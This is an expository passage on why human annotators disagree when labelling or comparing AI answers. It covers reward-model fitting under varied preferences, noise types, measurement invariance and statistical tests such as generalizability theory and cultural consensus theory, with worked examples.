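*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true values. In its tests, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. This adjustment is sensible when annotators lack the knowledge to judge an answer. But suppose a model assigns each judge a reliability level and still assumes that each answer has one score for everyone. In the college example, low-income students keep disagreeing with most other people, so the model would treat them as unreliable, as Dawid and Skene's method did with the judge who understood satire, and their influence would fall further.

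A model can instead give each judge, or each group of judges, separate scores. This accounts for differences in what people value, but the developer has to know at least which votes came from the same person, and anonymous votes don't include that information. Shirali and colleagues show that two votes from each person are enough to estimate how much preferences vary, because people with firm but opposing preferences repeat their choices more often than people who waver. They use this estimate to correct the standard fit. The correction is approximate, but it moved the results towards the average utility in their simulations.

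Comparisons can recover the average utility exactly if one person from every group judges every pair. The method keeps only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B equal the sum of the panel members' utility gaps between A and B. If four high-income students each have a gap of −1 and one low-income student has a gap of 10, the sum is 6, and dividing by five gives the correct mean of 1.2.

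However, such a panel would agree only about once in 190 comparisons, and it would never agree if the students didn't waver. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method of this type that trains the language model directly must discard every disagreement to find the right answer. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred answers of different lengths, training a reward model on unanimous votes raised its agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, so the standard fit was already fairly close. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires the developer to know the groups and collect enough votes from each.

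Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, don't divide people into groups, and ask how many times each person must judge the same pair. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability *p*. The probability of any sequence of *d* votes by that person is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *d*, so votes from the whole population determine only the averages of *p*, *p*², …, *pᵈ*. The utility gap between A and B is proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which isn't a polynomial. Two populations can therefore have the same averages but different mean utility gaps.

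Each extra repetition rules out more such pairs of populations. The number of repetitions needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of their methods stops collecting votes at a random point, usually after a few votes, and averaged at most 2.24 votes per person per task in one set of simulations.

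The number of votes needed from each person grows only logarithmically, but it also depends on how strongly people feel. Another of their methods estimates a person's utility gap from the number of votes for each option. If someone picks the same option five times out of five, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28. Low-income students would nearly always vote this way, although their real gain is 10. With five votes per student, the average estimate for the grant information would be about −0.29, which has the wrong sign. It would become positive only at 31 votes per student.

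Existing data fall far short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes may be on different requests. Their theory also requires a person's repeated votes to be independent. Someone who compares the same two answers 31 times will remember what they said before, which is why Lord and Novick imagined erasing Mr Brown's memory.

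Assumptions can replace some of these data. According to Aiyer and Shao, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to estimate average utility by assuming a kind of symmetry in how people's utilities vary. If utility gaps are spread symmetrically around their mean, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. The gaps in the college example aren't symmetric, because a few people gain much more than anyone loses.

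Even a complete set of scores for every judge would reflect how consistently people choose one answer over another, which can differ from how much better that answer is. Fixing a glaring spelling mistake could therefore raise an answer's score more than making its medical advice much safer. Averaging these scores across judges assumes that the same log-odds represent the same benefit to everyone, and more comparisons can't test that assumption.

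The company could instead ask users to rate how useful the information is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to people's utilities recovers the mean utility of every option, whatever the hidden context. But the ratings must be utilities on a common scale, and two students who benefit equally from an answer may rate it 6 and 9.

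## Kinds of disagreement: slips, severity, meaning and values

Two students who rate an equally useful answer 6 and 9 may differ only in how they use the scale. But people also give different ratings for reasons that have nothing to do with numbers. Suppose someone who has just learned that they have diabetes asks an AI assistant "Is it bad?" and gets an accurate but blunt answer. One judge rates its helpfulness 9 out of 10, and another rates it 6. There are at least five possible explanations:

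- The second judge made a *slip*, such as clicking the wrong number or missing a paragraph, and would probably answer differently next time.
- The second judge is more *severe*, and gives almost every answer a lower rating than the first judge does.
- The item is *ambiguous*. "Is it bad?" could be about diabetes in general or about this person's test results, and the answer may suit one question better than the other.
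- The judges *read the construct differently*. The first takes "helpful" to mean informative, and the second takes it to mean emotionally supportive.
- The judges have *different values*. Both take "helpful" to mean good for this person overall, and both find the answer informative but cold. The second judge minds the coldness more.

Disagreements about meaning and disagreements about values are the easiest to confuse. One way to distinguish them is to tell both judges that "helpful" means good for this person overall. Their judgments should then converge if they had only read the word differently, but not if they hold different values.

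### A model with a term for each source

The simple labelling equation that Chew and colleagues start from has a single error term, which absorbs everything except the item's value. Their full model splits it up:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ).

Yᵢⱼₜ is the label that judge *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*, and the terms in brackets determine how probable each label is:

- μⱼ is the item's value as the population of judges understands it.
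- δᵢⱼ is judge *i*'s own lasting deviation from that value on that item, so μⱼ + δᵢⱼ represents what the judge considers correct.
- βⱼ is the item's ambiguity or difficulty.
- ρᵢ is the judge's tendency across all items.
- σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise, such as the effect of tiredness.

Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with remarks that two annotators label as offensive or not. With "Oh, that's just perfect", both annotators change their labels between occasions because the remark depends on context they don't have (βⱼ). With "Whatever you say, boss", both regard sarcasm as offensive, but one of them regularly misses it (ρᵢ). Chew and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotator doesn't stand by it when looking back. This is a sensible test for slips, but someone who regularly misses sarcasm may miss it on review too, and would then seem to hold a different view.

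A term that is the same for everyone, like βⱼ, can't by itself make people differ. Adding it to each rating would raise or lower all of them equally, creating a shared bias. In the version of the model for labels with a correct answer, the term instead changes every judge's chance of being right. If that chance falls from 95 to 55 percent, the probability that two independent judges disagree about a yes/no label rises from about 10 to about 50 percent.

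Severity can fall under ρᵢ or δᵢⱼ, and the ratings would look the same in both cases. A severe judge may share everyone's opinions but use lower numbers, which makes ρᵢ unusual, or may hold answers to a higher standard, which makes δᵢⱼ negative on every item.

The model also has no separate terms for differences in interpretation and differences in values. Chew and colleagues describe δᵢⱼ as covering differences in how an annotator "interprets or evaluates" an item. Asking the same people the same question again can separate lasting disagreement from momentary noise. Separating lasting differences in interpretation from lasting differences in values requires a different question.

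Whether a label is an error also depends on whose view we take as correct. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items from a task in which four annotators decided whether one statement follows from another. The annotators also explained their labels, and two months later they judged whether each explanation made sense. An item was called ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label as valid. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items when an error meant departing from the group's best-supported label, but about a third lower when it meant giving a label whose explanation the annotator later rejected. The first result follows partly from the definition of "ambiguous", but the second suggests that people often stood by their labels on the items where others disagreed with them.

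### Is pattern noise error?

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide disagreement differently, into three types, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. *Level noise* is variation in people's average responses, as when some judges give longer sentences than others. *Pattern noise* is variation in how people respond to specific cases, as when underwriters price a particular policy differently. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

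In the earlier table, three judges rated the harmfulness of three texts. Judge 2's average was 70 and the average of all nine ratings was 53.3, so Judge 2's level was 16.7 points high. Text A averaged 80, so we would expect Judge 2 to give it 96.7, but the actual rating was 90. The remaining −6.7 is pattern noise or occasion noise, and we can't tell which because each judge rated each text only once. Across the whole table, level noise makes up seven eighths of the variance around the texts' averages.

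The two schemes roughly correspond:

| Source of disagreement | Term in Chew and colleagues' model | Type of noise | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | σᵢⱼₜ | Occasion | More answers, shorter sessions |
| Severity | ρᵢ, or the same δᵢⱼ on every item | Level | Adjusting for each judge's average |
| Ambiguous item | βⱼ | Pattern or occasion | More context |
| Different reading | δᵢⱼ | Mostly pattern | A clearer question |
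| Different values | δᵢⱼ | Mostly pattern | Changing someone's mind |

The word "noise" suggests that all of this is error. Harvard Kennedy School's description of the book explains noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". Whether judgments should be identical depends on what they are for.

In criminal sentencing there is a good case that judgments should match. In a 1977 survey of 47 judges, cited in Econlib's review of the book, recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from thirty days to five years. Even if no one knows the right sentence, it is unfair for similar defendants to receive very different sentences depending on which judge hears the case. Pattern noise can therefore be an error without a known correct answer, as long as there is some other reason the judgments should match.

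Matching isn't sufficient, of course. If every judge gave every burglar five years, there would be no noise at all.

A company that asks people which answer they prefer usually has no such reason to want them to agree. Li and colleagues told their judges to rate harmfulness according to their own values, so some of the pattern noise in those ratings is the differences in values that the researchers asked for. The same variation would be a problem among moderators who were supposed to enforce one rule.

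Even where noise is error, the unusual judgment isn't necessarily the wrong one. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says that noise is a statistical phenomenon that nobody can identify in any particular judgment. A sentence of thirty days and a sentence of five years can't both be right, but we can't tell which is wrong from the difference between them.

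### Two hard cases

The same votes on which answer is most "helpful" could come from different readings of the word or from different values. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, annotators may read "helpful" as informative, supportive or actionable. But an annotator who understood the question perfectly well might still choose the most supportive answer, because they think someone who has just had bad news needs support more than facts.

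Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish legitimate variation from annotation errors, in which people choose labels for invalid reasons. They count misunderstanding the instructions as an error, which seems right when the instructions are clear. But if the only instruction is "choose the more helpful answer", none of the three annotators has misunderstood it.

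Experts can disagree in a way that fits none of the five kinds. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts who tested AI systems for mental health to different clinical philosophies. These presumably include values, but they also include beliefs about what works. Two clinicians could want the same outcome for a patient and mean the same thing by "safe", yet disagree about whether a firm or a gentle reply is more likely to achieve that outcome. This disagreement would last as long as one about values, but research on patients could settle it.

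The other hard case is when two people agree on what a remark means but not on whether it is offensive. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) includes a Reddit comment asking why Ukrainian refugees in Poland thought it was okay to take part in a protest there. The annotators' consensus was that the comment implied the refugees were behaving badly. Someone could accept that interpretation and still not find the comment offensive. The labelling scheme allows for this because annotators label what a comment implies separately from who believes that implication or wants it to be true.

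Two such people don't necessarily differ in values. They may agree on what the remark means but interpret the question differently, since "offensive" could mean that the remark offends the person answering, that it would offend the refugees, or that it breaks the forum's rules. Even if they agree on both meanings, a yes/no label doesn't show whether they disagree about how offensive the remark is or only about how offensive a remark must be to get a yes.

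### Measurement invariance

Different readings are a problem for *measurement invariance*, the condition that a question measures the same construct in the same way for every group of judges. More precisely, if *c* is the value of the construct, then for every group

P(answer | *c*, group) = P(answer | *c*).

Once we know the value of the construct, a judge's group shouldn't help us predict their answer. Chew and colleagues note that psychologists routinely test for this, and that a single combined score isn't meaningful if the condition fails.

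Suppose two equally large groups of judges consider the blunt answer about diabetes. Everyone would rate it 90 out of 100 for being informative and 30 for being supportive. If one group reads "helpful" as informative and the other reads it as supportive, the first will rate its helpfulness 90 and the second 30. The groups hold the same opinions of the answer, but each has reported a different one, so invariance fails. If the judges are instead asked separately how informative and how supportive the answer is, the groups will agree on both.

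Now suppose that everyone reads "helpful" as good for this person overall, but one group gives three quarters of the weight to information and the other gives three quarters to support. The first group's rating is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75, and the second's is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45. These ratings accurately reflect two different opinions, so a more precise wording of the question would measure the disagreement more precisely but not remove it.

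A developer could still close the gap by instructing everyone to weigh information and support equally. All the ratings would then be 60, but the developer would have settled the disagreement, and the ratings would no longer show what either group thinks is best for the patient.

Invariance holds in the second example if the construct is each judge's opinion, because the opinions really are different. It fails if the construct is a single degree of helpfulness that belongs to the answer, because the same answer gets 75 from one group and 45 from the other. At least one group is then wrong about how helpful the answer is, but we still can't find out which by rewording the question.

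### What people have found by sorting disagreements

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why judges disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories in four classes from 100 disagreements in each dataset:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
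| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

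This is probably right about length and format, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers, not the annotators, assigned the causes, and when three of the researchers sorted 50 more disagreements from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The table also has no category for slips, so if an annotator clicked the wrong button and the two answers differed in length, the disagreement could easily end up under "length".

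The "errors" category covers mistakes in the AI's answers, such as invented facts, so it doesn't fill this gap. A disagreement would count whether a judge overlooked an invented fact, which is a mistake, or noticed it and didn't much mind, which is a preference. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that fewer than a quarter of disagreements should be attributed to pure annotation error, but its categories don't measure annotation error.

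The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly failed to reflect disagreement among judges. One of them, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when judges agreed. The gap was still 1.34 points when some judges strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of these (42.6 percent), they split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues think these splits reflect different thresholds for what counts as hate speech.

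Their best evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs of annotators who labeled these 405 posts differently, 58 percent had an overlap of at least half, measured as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words, and those annotators seem unlikely to have misread the post.

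Annotators could also label the same words differently because they have different definitions of hate speech. One might think it has to attack a group, while another thinks a slur is enough. They would then differ in how they read the term, not in their thresholds or values. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post they can't separate real differences in threshold from noise. In the other 545 disputed posts, at least one annotator chose "normal", so more than half of the disputes were partly about whether the post was objectionable at all.

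They also report that a model trained on majority labels matched the majority label on about 80 percent of undisputed posts and 58 percent of disputed ones. Two alternatives, one of which modelled annotators separately, did no better on the disputed posts. When three annotators disagree about a post, its majority label is probably harder to predict, whatever the reason they disagree, so the drop doesn't show that they had different values.

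Sometimes people choose differently without disagreeing. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark which AI answers were acceptable, with no limit on how many they could accept. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79 percent), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers a hidden consensus, which picking a single winner would discard.

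The 79 percent figure shows that participants accepted most answers, but not that they agreed at all about which ones were acceptable. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 percent. If they had instead accepted each answer at random with a probability of 65 percent, an answer would have had a 72 percent chance of getting at least two of its three votes, and about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more such answers.

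A simpler and more useful finding from the same study is that participants accepted more than one answer to a prompt in 225 of 321 cases (70 percent). If two people both accept answers A and B but have to choose one, they may choose differently. The dataset will then record a disagreement, though neither person would say they disagreed.

Schouten and colleagues found something similar when they asked annotators to review their own disagreements. The annotators had already agreed on the toxicity of 47 English comments, but their answers to eight detailed questions about what the comments implied were identical in 34 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, the lowest figure was 72 percent. In most of the remaining differences, annotators still disagreed but thought the other answers rested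 on a valid understanding of the comment. The sample is small, and people may be generous about colleagues' answers, but asking annotators why they disagreed gives better evidence than guessing from the labels.

### How much a clearer task can remove

These results also support a more traditional view that much disagreement comes from badly designed tasks. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that researchers can minimize noise by writing clear instructions, giving annotators practice rounds, keeping tasks short, and running a pilot study to see what people disagree about and why. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) similarly argues that some disagreement researchers dismiss as irreducible subjectivity comes from how they designed their labels, and suggests that more effort at the start could have prevented it.

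They have a strong case for at least three of the five kinds of disagreement. Shorter tasks should reduce slips, practice rounds can bring severe and lenient judges closer together, and clearer questions reduce differences in how judges read them. About a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sorted involved an underspecified request, so more context might have helped there too. Even Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the distinction between hateful and offensive posts with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement. It would be premature to call a disagreement a conflict of values before trying remedies like these.

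Kraus and Kroll expect some disagreement to remain even after the remedies. They think there is a single right answer for tasks like counting how often a name appears in a document, but not for tasks like identifying sexist language, where people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs. For tasks of the second kind, they advise against trying to define the concept exhaustively. They retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by type of violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. They succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Measuring the coders' agreement could not reveal this problem, but asking some ordinary viewers to compare the two programmes probably would have.

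## Testing whether judges are measuring the same thing

Researchers usually summarize disagreement with an agreement score, which can't show where the disagreement comes from. Suppose two judges each label a thousand texts as harmful or harmless and agree on 820 of them. They may share the same view of every text but each independently click the wrong label a tenth of the time, which would give an expected agreement rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Or they may make no errors but hold opposite views of 180 texts. If each judge labels half of the texts harmful, Cohen's kappa is 0.64 in both cases.

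Asking the same judges again would separate these explanations, since careless ones would repeat only about 82 percent of their labels.

It also helps if every judge rates every item, because otherwise a text may get low ratings only because it went to severe judges. If some differences between judges persist, information about the judges, such as their training or first language, can show whether people with similar backgrounds share those differences.

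### Splitting the spread of ratings

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, uses such data to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in ratings. Suppose three judges rate the harmfulness of three texts and rate them again two months later. Each cell gives one judge's two ratings of one text.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Judge's mean |
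|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 85, 95 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | 60 |
| Judge 2 | 65, 75 | 70, 50 | 25, 15 | 50 |
| Judge 3 | 55, 45 | 40, 40 | 35, 25 | 40 |
| Text's mean | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

We can split the spread into four parts, starting with the smallest unit.

1. *Residual.* Half the squared difference between a judge's two ratings of a text estimates the variance of momentary error. Three pairs of ratings are identical, five differ by 10 and one differs by 20, so the average is (5 × 50 + 200)/9 = 50.
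2. *Judge-by-item.* Judge 1's mean is 10 above the overall mean, and Text A's mean is 70, so we would expect Judge 1 to give Text A about 80. The average of the two ratings is 90, which leaves 10 points unexplained. Six of the nine cells have a leftover of 10 in one direction or the other, and the squares add up to 600. We divide by 4, because four leftovers determine the other five, and get 150. Each cell averages two ratings, so 25 of this is momentary error. That leaves 125.
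3. *Judge.* The judges' means (60, 50 and 40) have a variance of 100. Each mean covers only three texts, so a third of the 150 gets into this figure by chance, leaving 50.
4. *Item.* The texts' means (70, 50 and 30) have a variance of 400. Subtracting the same 50 leaves 350.

Among ratings of the same text, the variance is therefore 50 + 125 + 50 = 225, and momentary error accounts for only 50 of it. The largest part, 125, comes from judges who rate particular texts higher or lower than their general severity would predict, and do so both times. (Real estimates need many more judges and texts than this.)

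Now suppose the judges had rated each text only once, so we had just the first number in each cell. The same calculation gives a leftover variance of 175, which we can't divide further. Here, 125 of it comes from lasting differences and 50 from momentary error, but judges with no lasting views about particular texts could also produce 175 by rating erratically. Most datasets for AI training have at most one rating from each judge for each item, so we can't use them to separate lasting differences from momentary error.

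Someone who only wants a precise estimate of the average judge's rating doesn't need to separate these sources of variance. If six judges each rate a text once, the error variance of their average is 225/6, or 37.5, regardless of how the 175 is divided. Having three judges rate it twice requires the same number of ratings but gives an error variance of 66.7, because repetition reduces only the momentary part. Severity matters less when comparing texts rated by the same judges, since a judge's severity shifts the ratings of all the texts equally.

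The division matters more to someone who wants to know whether disagreement is a mistake. But the judge-by-item part shows only that a difference persists, not whether it comes from values, a different reading or a repeated misunderstanding, such as missing the same joke twice.

Repeated ratings can give a misleading estimate of random error. If judges remember their first answers and repeat them, momentary error will look too small and lasting differences too large. The opposite happens when judges change their answers after learning something about the subject, because those changes are counted as error even though they weren't mistakes.

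### Looking for a single answer key

Another test needs only one answer to each question from each person, provided everyone answers the same questions. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, designed it for anthropologists who know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants to trust. Their *cultural consensus theory* estimates both the answers and each informant's reliability from the pattern of agreement among informants. Dawid and Skene's method estimates similar things, but Romney and colleagues added a check on whether the informants share one set of answers.

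The theory makes three assumptions:

- The same answer key applies to every informant.
- Informants answer independently of one another, given that key.
- Each informant has the same chance *D* of knowing the answer to any question. This chance is the informant's *competence*.

An informant who doesn't know the answer guesses. On true/false questions, informants *i* and *j* therefore give the same answer either because both know it or because at least one of them guesses luckily:

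P(match) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/2.

Rearranging gives 2P(match) − 1 = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ, where the left side is two informants' agreement corrected for guessing. For example, two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 have a corrected agreement of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which means they match on 70 percent of questions.

If all judges share an answer key, the corrected agreement between any two of them must equal the product of their competences. Suppose four judges form two camps of two. Members of the same camp always agree, and members of different camps agree half the time, as they would by chance. The corrected agreement is then 1 within each camp and 0 between camps. No set of competences can produce this pattern, because the 1s require every judge to have a competence of 1 and the 0s require at least one judge to have a competence of 0.

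Real data are never this clean, so researchers use factor analysis to find a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would reproduce a table of agreements. Each factor has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. Romney and colleagues accept a single answer key if the first eigenvalue is several times as large as the second, the remaining ones are small and decline slowly, and every informant has a positive value on the first factor. A common rule of thumb is now that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second.

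They tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true/false general-knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five, and the estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The inferred answer key was right on all but one question.

Romney and colleagues also reanalysed interviews in which people in a Guatemalan town had sorted 27 diseases. When 24 people sorted them into contagious and not contagious, the first factor accounted for 69 percent of the variance and the second for 8 percent, so the data passed the test. When 23 people sorted them by whether they needed cold remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. Romney and colleagues tested whether the other 12 formed a separate culture, but this subset also failed. They concluded that the informants had no coherent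 shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

Failing the test doesn't identify the cause. Romney and colleagues say that the questions may not belong to one cultural domain, the informants may not share knowledge of it, or something else may have gone wrong. They also say that the model is for shared beliefs, and that "idiosyncratic preferences" need other models. A developer who asks people which answer they like better is collecting something close to those preferences.

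Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the eigenvalues summarize agreement across all the questions, and judges can pass while consistently disagreeing about some of them. Suppose 20 judges label 100 texts and make no mistakes. They all agree about 80 texts, but on each of the other 20, the same 12 judges give one answer and the other 8 give the opposite answer. The corrected agreement is 1 within each group and 0.6 between them. The first eigenvalue is more than four times the second, and every judge has a positive value on the first factor, so the data pass. The method would then assign a probability close to 1 to the majority's answer on all 20 disputed texts. The two groups could disagree completely about roughly a quarter of the texts before the ratio of the eigenvalues fell to three.

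Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, suggest judging the model by how well its answer key and competence scores predict people's answers. This is a more direct check, but a single figure for the whole dataset can still hide the split. In the example, the majority's answers would match 92 percent of all the labels but only 60 percent of those on the 20 disputed texts, which one can find only by looking at texts individually. Romney and colleagues themselves warn against relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question.

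### Items that work differently across groups

Psychologists who develop tests check items for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when members of two groups tend to answer an item differently even though they are alike in whatever the whole test measures. It is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item.

For yes/no harm labels, judges are similar in the relevant way if they are equally severe overall. We can estimate a judge's severity from how many other texts they call harmful. Suppose 70 percent of younger judges and 30 percent of older ones are strict, and the rest are lenient. The table gives the share of each group that calls each of two texts harmful.

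| Text | Judges | Lenient | Strict | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Younger | 20% | 80% | 62% |
| X | Older | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| Y | Younger | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| Y | Older | 20% | 60% | 32% |

The groups differ on both texts, but on X the gap comes entirely from severity. Younger and older judges of equal severity are equally likely to call X harmful. On Y, a younger judge's odds of calling the text harmful are six times those of an older judge of equal severity. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard way to look for such differences, compares the groups at each level of severity and combines the odds ratios, which here would give 1 for X and 6 for Y.

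Y's odds ratio of 6 could arise because the text contains slang that only younger people recognize as an insult, or because both groups recognize the insult but disagree about how much it matters. A result like this is a reason to ask some judges about the text.

The test can also miss differences. It can only compare judges on characteristics that someone has recorded, and age may not be the relevant one. If older judges understood "harmful" more narrowly on every text, they would look lenient. The test would then match them with lenient younger judges, and no single text would stand out.

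### Five hundred items and four annotators

The test for differential functioning requires many judges in each group, but a small panel can provide other evidence if its members also review their own work. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents such a dataset, the one with 500 items and four annotators that Chew and colleagues later analysed.

The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They labeled a pair of statements "entailment" if the first (the premise) implied the second (the hypothesis), "contradiction" if it ruled the second out, and "neutral" if it did neither. They could give an item more than one label, and they produced 1,933 labels with explanations. In a second round, they reviewed everyone's explanations, including their own, without names. Chew and colleagues put this round two months after the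 first, while Weber-Genzel and colleagues say the interval was a month or longer.

One premise was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost up to $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise doesn't give a maximum price. A third chose entailment, which all four later rejected. The fourth chose contradiction and later rejected it, although two of the others thought the explanation for it made sense.

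Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it to that item still accepts their own explanation. That is a better reason to remove a label than its rarity. The annotators stood by 89 percent of their explanations. Removing the labels that failed this check raised Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, from 0.35 to 0.50. But the average number of different labels per item fell from about 1.8 to 1.5, so mistakes that people could recognize explained only part of the disagreement. The researchers drew the items from a collection selected for earlier disagreement, so the low initial score doesn't mean that people generally disagree this much about such statements.

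In Chew and colleagues' analysis, sentence length, shared words and most other features of the text were weak predictors of whether annotators chose a label other than the best-supported one. Ambiguity raised the odds that they did so about ninefold (odds ratio 9.05, 95% CI 7.31 to 11.20), but lowered the odds that they later rejected their own explanation (odds ratio 0.68, 95% CI 0.50 to 0.92).

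They also modelled all 7,710 usable judgments about explanations to estimate how much approval varied with the *labeler* who wrote the explanation, the *judge* who assessed it, the item, and the particular pairing of labeler and judge. The model's estimates are in log-odds, so the table converts each standard deviation into approval rates. An average explanation had about a 90 percent chance of approval.

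| Source | Standard deviation | Approval rate one SD below average | Approval rate one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 76% | 97% |
| Item | 0.97 | 78% | 96% |
| Labeler–judge pairing | 0.48 | 86% | 94% |
| Labeler | 0.13 | 89% | 92% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that a model in which each annotator has an individual truth fits the task better than one in which everyone shares a single truth. Their main evidence is that annotators differed in stable ways and that some pairs consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did.

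The data don't fully support this conclusion. Before presenting the results, Chew and colleagues say that if there is a single truth, variation between items should be much larger than any other kind. If there are individual truths, variation between labelers and between pairings should be much larger than variation between items. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) were 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labelers, so the data clearly don't meet the condition for individual truths. They don't meet the condition for a single truth either, because the variance between judges was 1.16. The results look like a mixture of the two, which is what Chew and colleagues expect for most tasks.

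The large variance between judges is also weak evidence for individual truths. Some people approved explanations more readily than others, but they could agree on the right label and differ only in how strict they are.

Differences in severity may also explain why the results varied so much between annotators when they reviewed their own labels. The variance between annotators was 1.41, but each annotator was both labeler and judge, so it could reflect how many mistakes they made or how strictly they judged them. The larger model separates the two roles, and its variances for judge (1.16), labeler (0.02) and pairing (0.23) also add up to 1.41. With so few people, the exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the annotators differed mainly in how strictly they reviewed explanations and hardly at all in how good their explanations were.

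The pairings are the best evidence for different ways of reasoning, but in four of the sixteen, annotators judged their own explanations. If people find their own reasoning more convincing than other people's, this alone would produce some variation between pairings. Chew and colleagues point out other possible causes, such as two annotators relying on the same shortcut or having learned from the same examples, or a split between experts and novices. The panel was made up of students and one of the researchers, so its members could easily have differed in expertise. Chew and colleagues therefore describe their diagnostic as evidence for individual truths, not proof.

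The judge-by-item part, as in the table of harm ratings, would measure individual truths more directly, but the model has no such term. An annotator's unusual but firm view of the newspaper example would end up mostly in unexplained variation. The study doesn't measure momentary error well either, because nobody labelled an item twice. Chew and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.22 between "trials", but these are two ways of coding the same label as right or wrong, one of which takes the explanation into account.

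The lower odds of self-rejected errors on ambiguous items may also come partly from the definition of ambiguity. Someone who gives an unusual label and stands by it tends to make the item ambiguous, because annotators have then accepted more than one label. On an unambiguous item, someone who gave a rival label cannot have stood by it. The definition alone therefore pushes the odds ratio for self-rejected errors below 1. Measuring ambiguity with a separate group of readers would avoid the problem.

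Finally, there were only four annotators. Even if we knew each annotator's tendency exactly, a standard deviation of 1.08 estimated from four people would be compatible with a population value anywhere from about 0.6 to 4, assuming a normal distribution. The estimate for items is much more precise because there were 500 of them. So the claim that annotators vary more than items depends on the less certain of the two estimates.

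### Biases that everyone shares

These tests all compare judges with one another or with themselves, so they can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. Suppose the three judges in the harm example overlook the same risk and rate every text 10 points too low. Correcting the mistake would add 10 to every rating, which would change the means but not the differences between ratings, so the four parts of the variance would stay the same.

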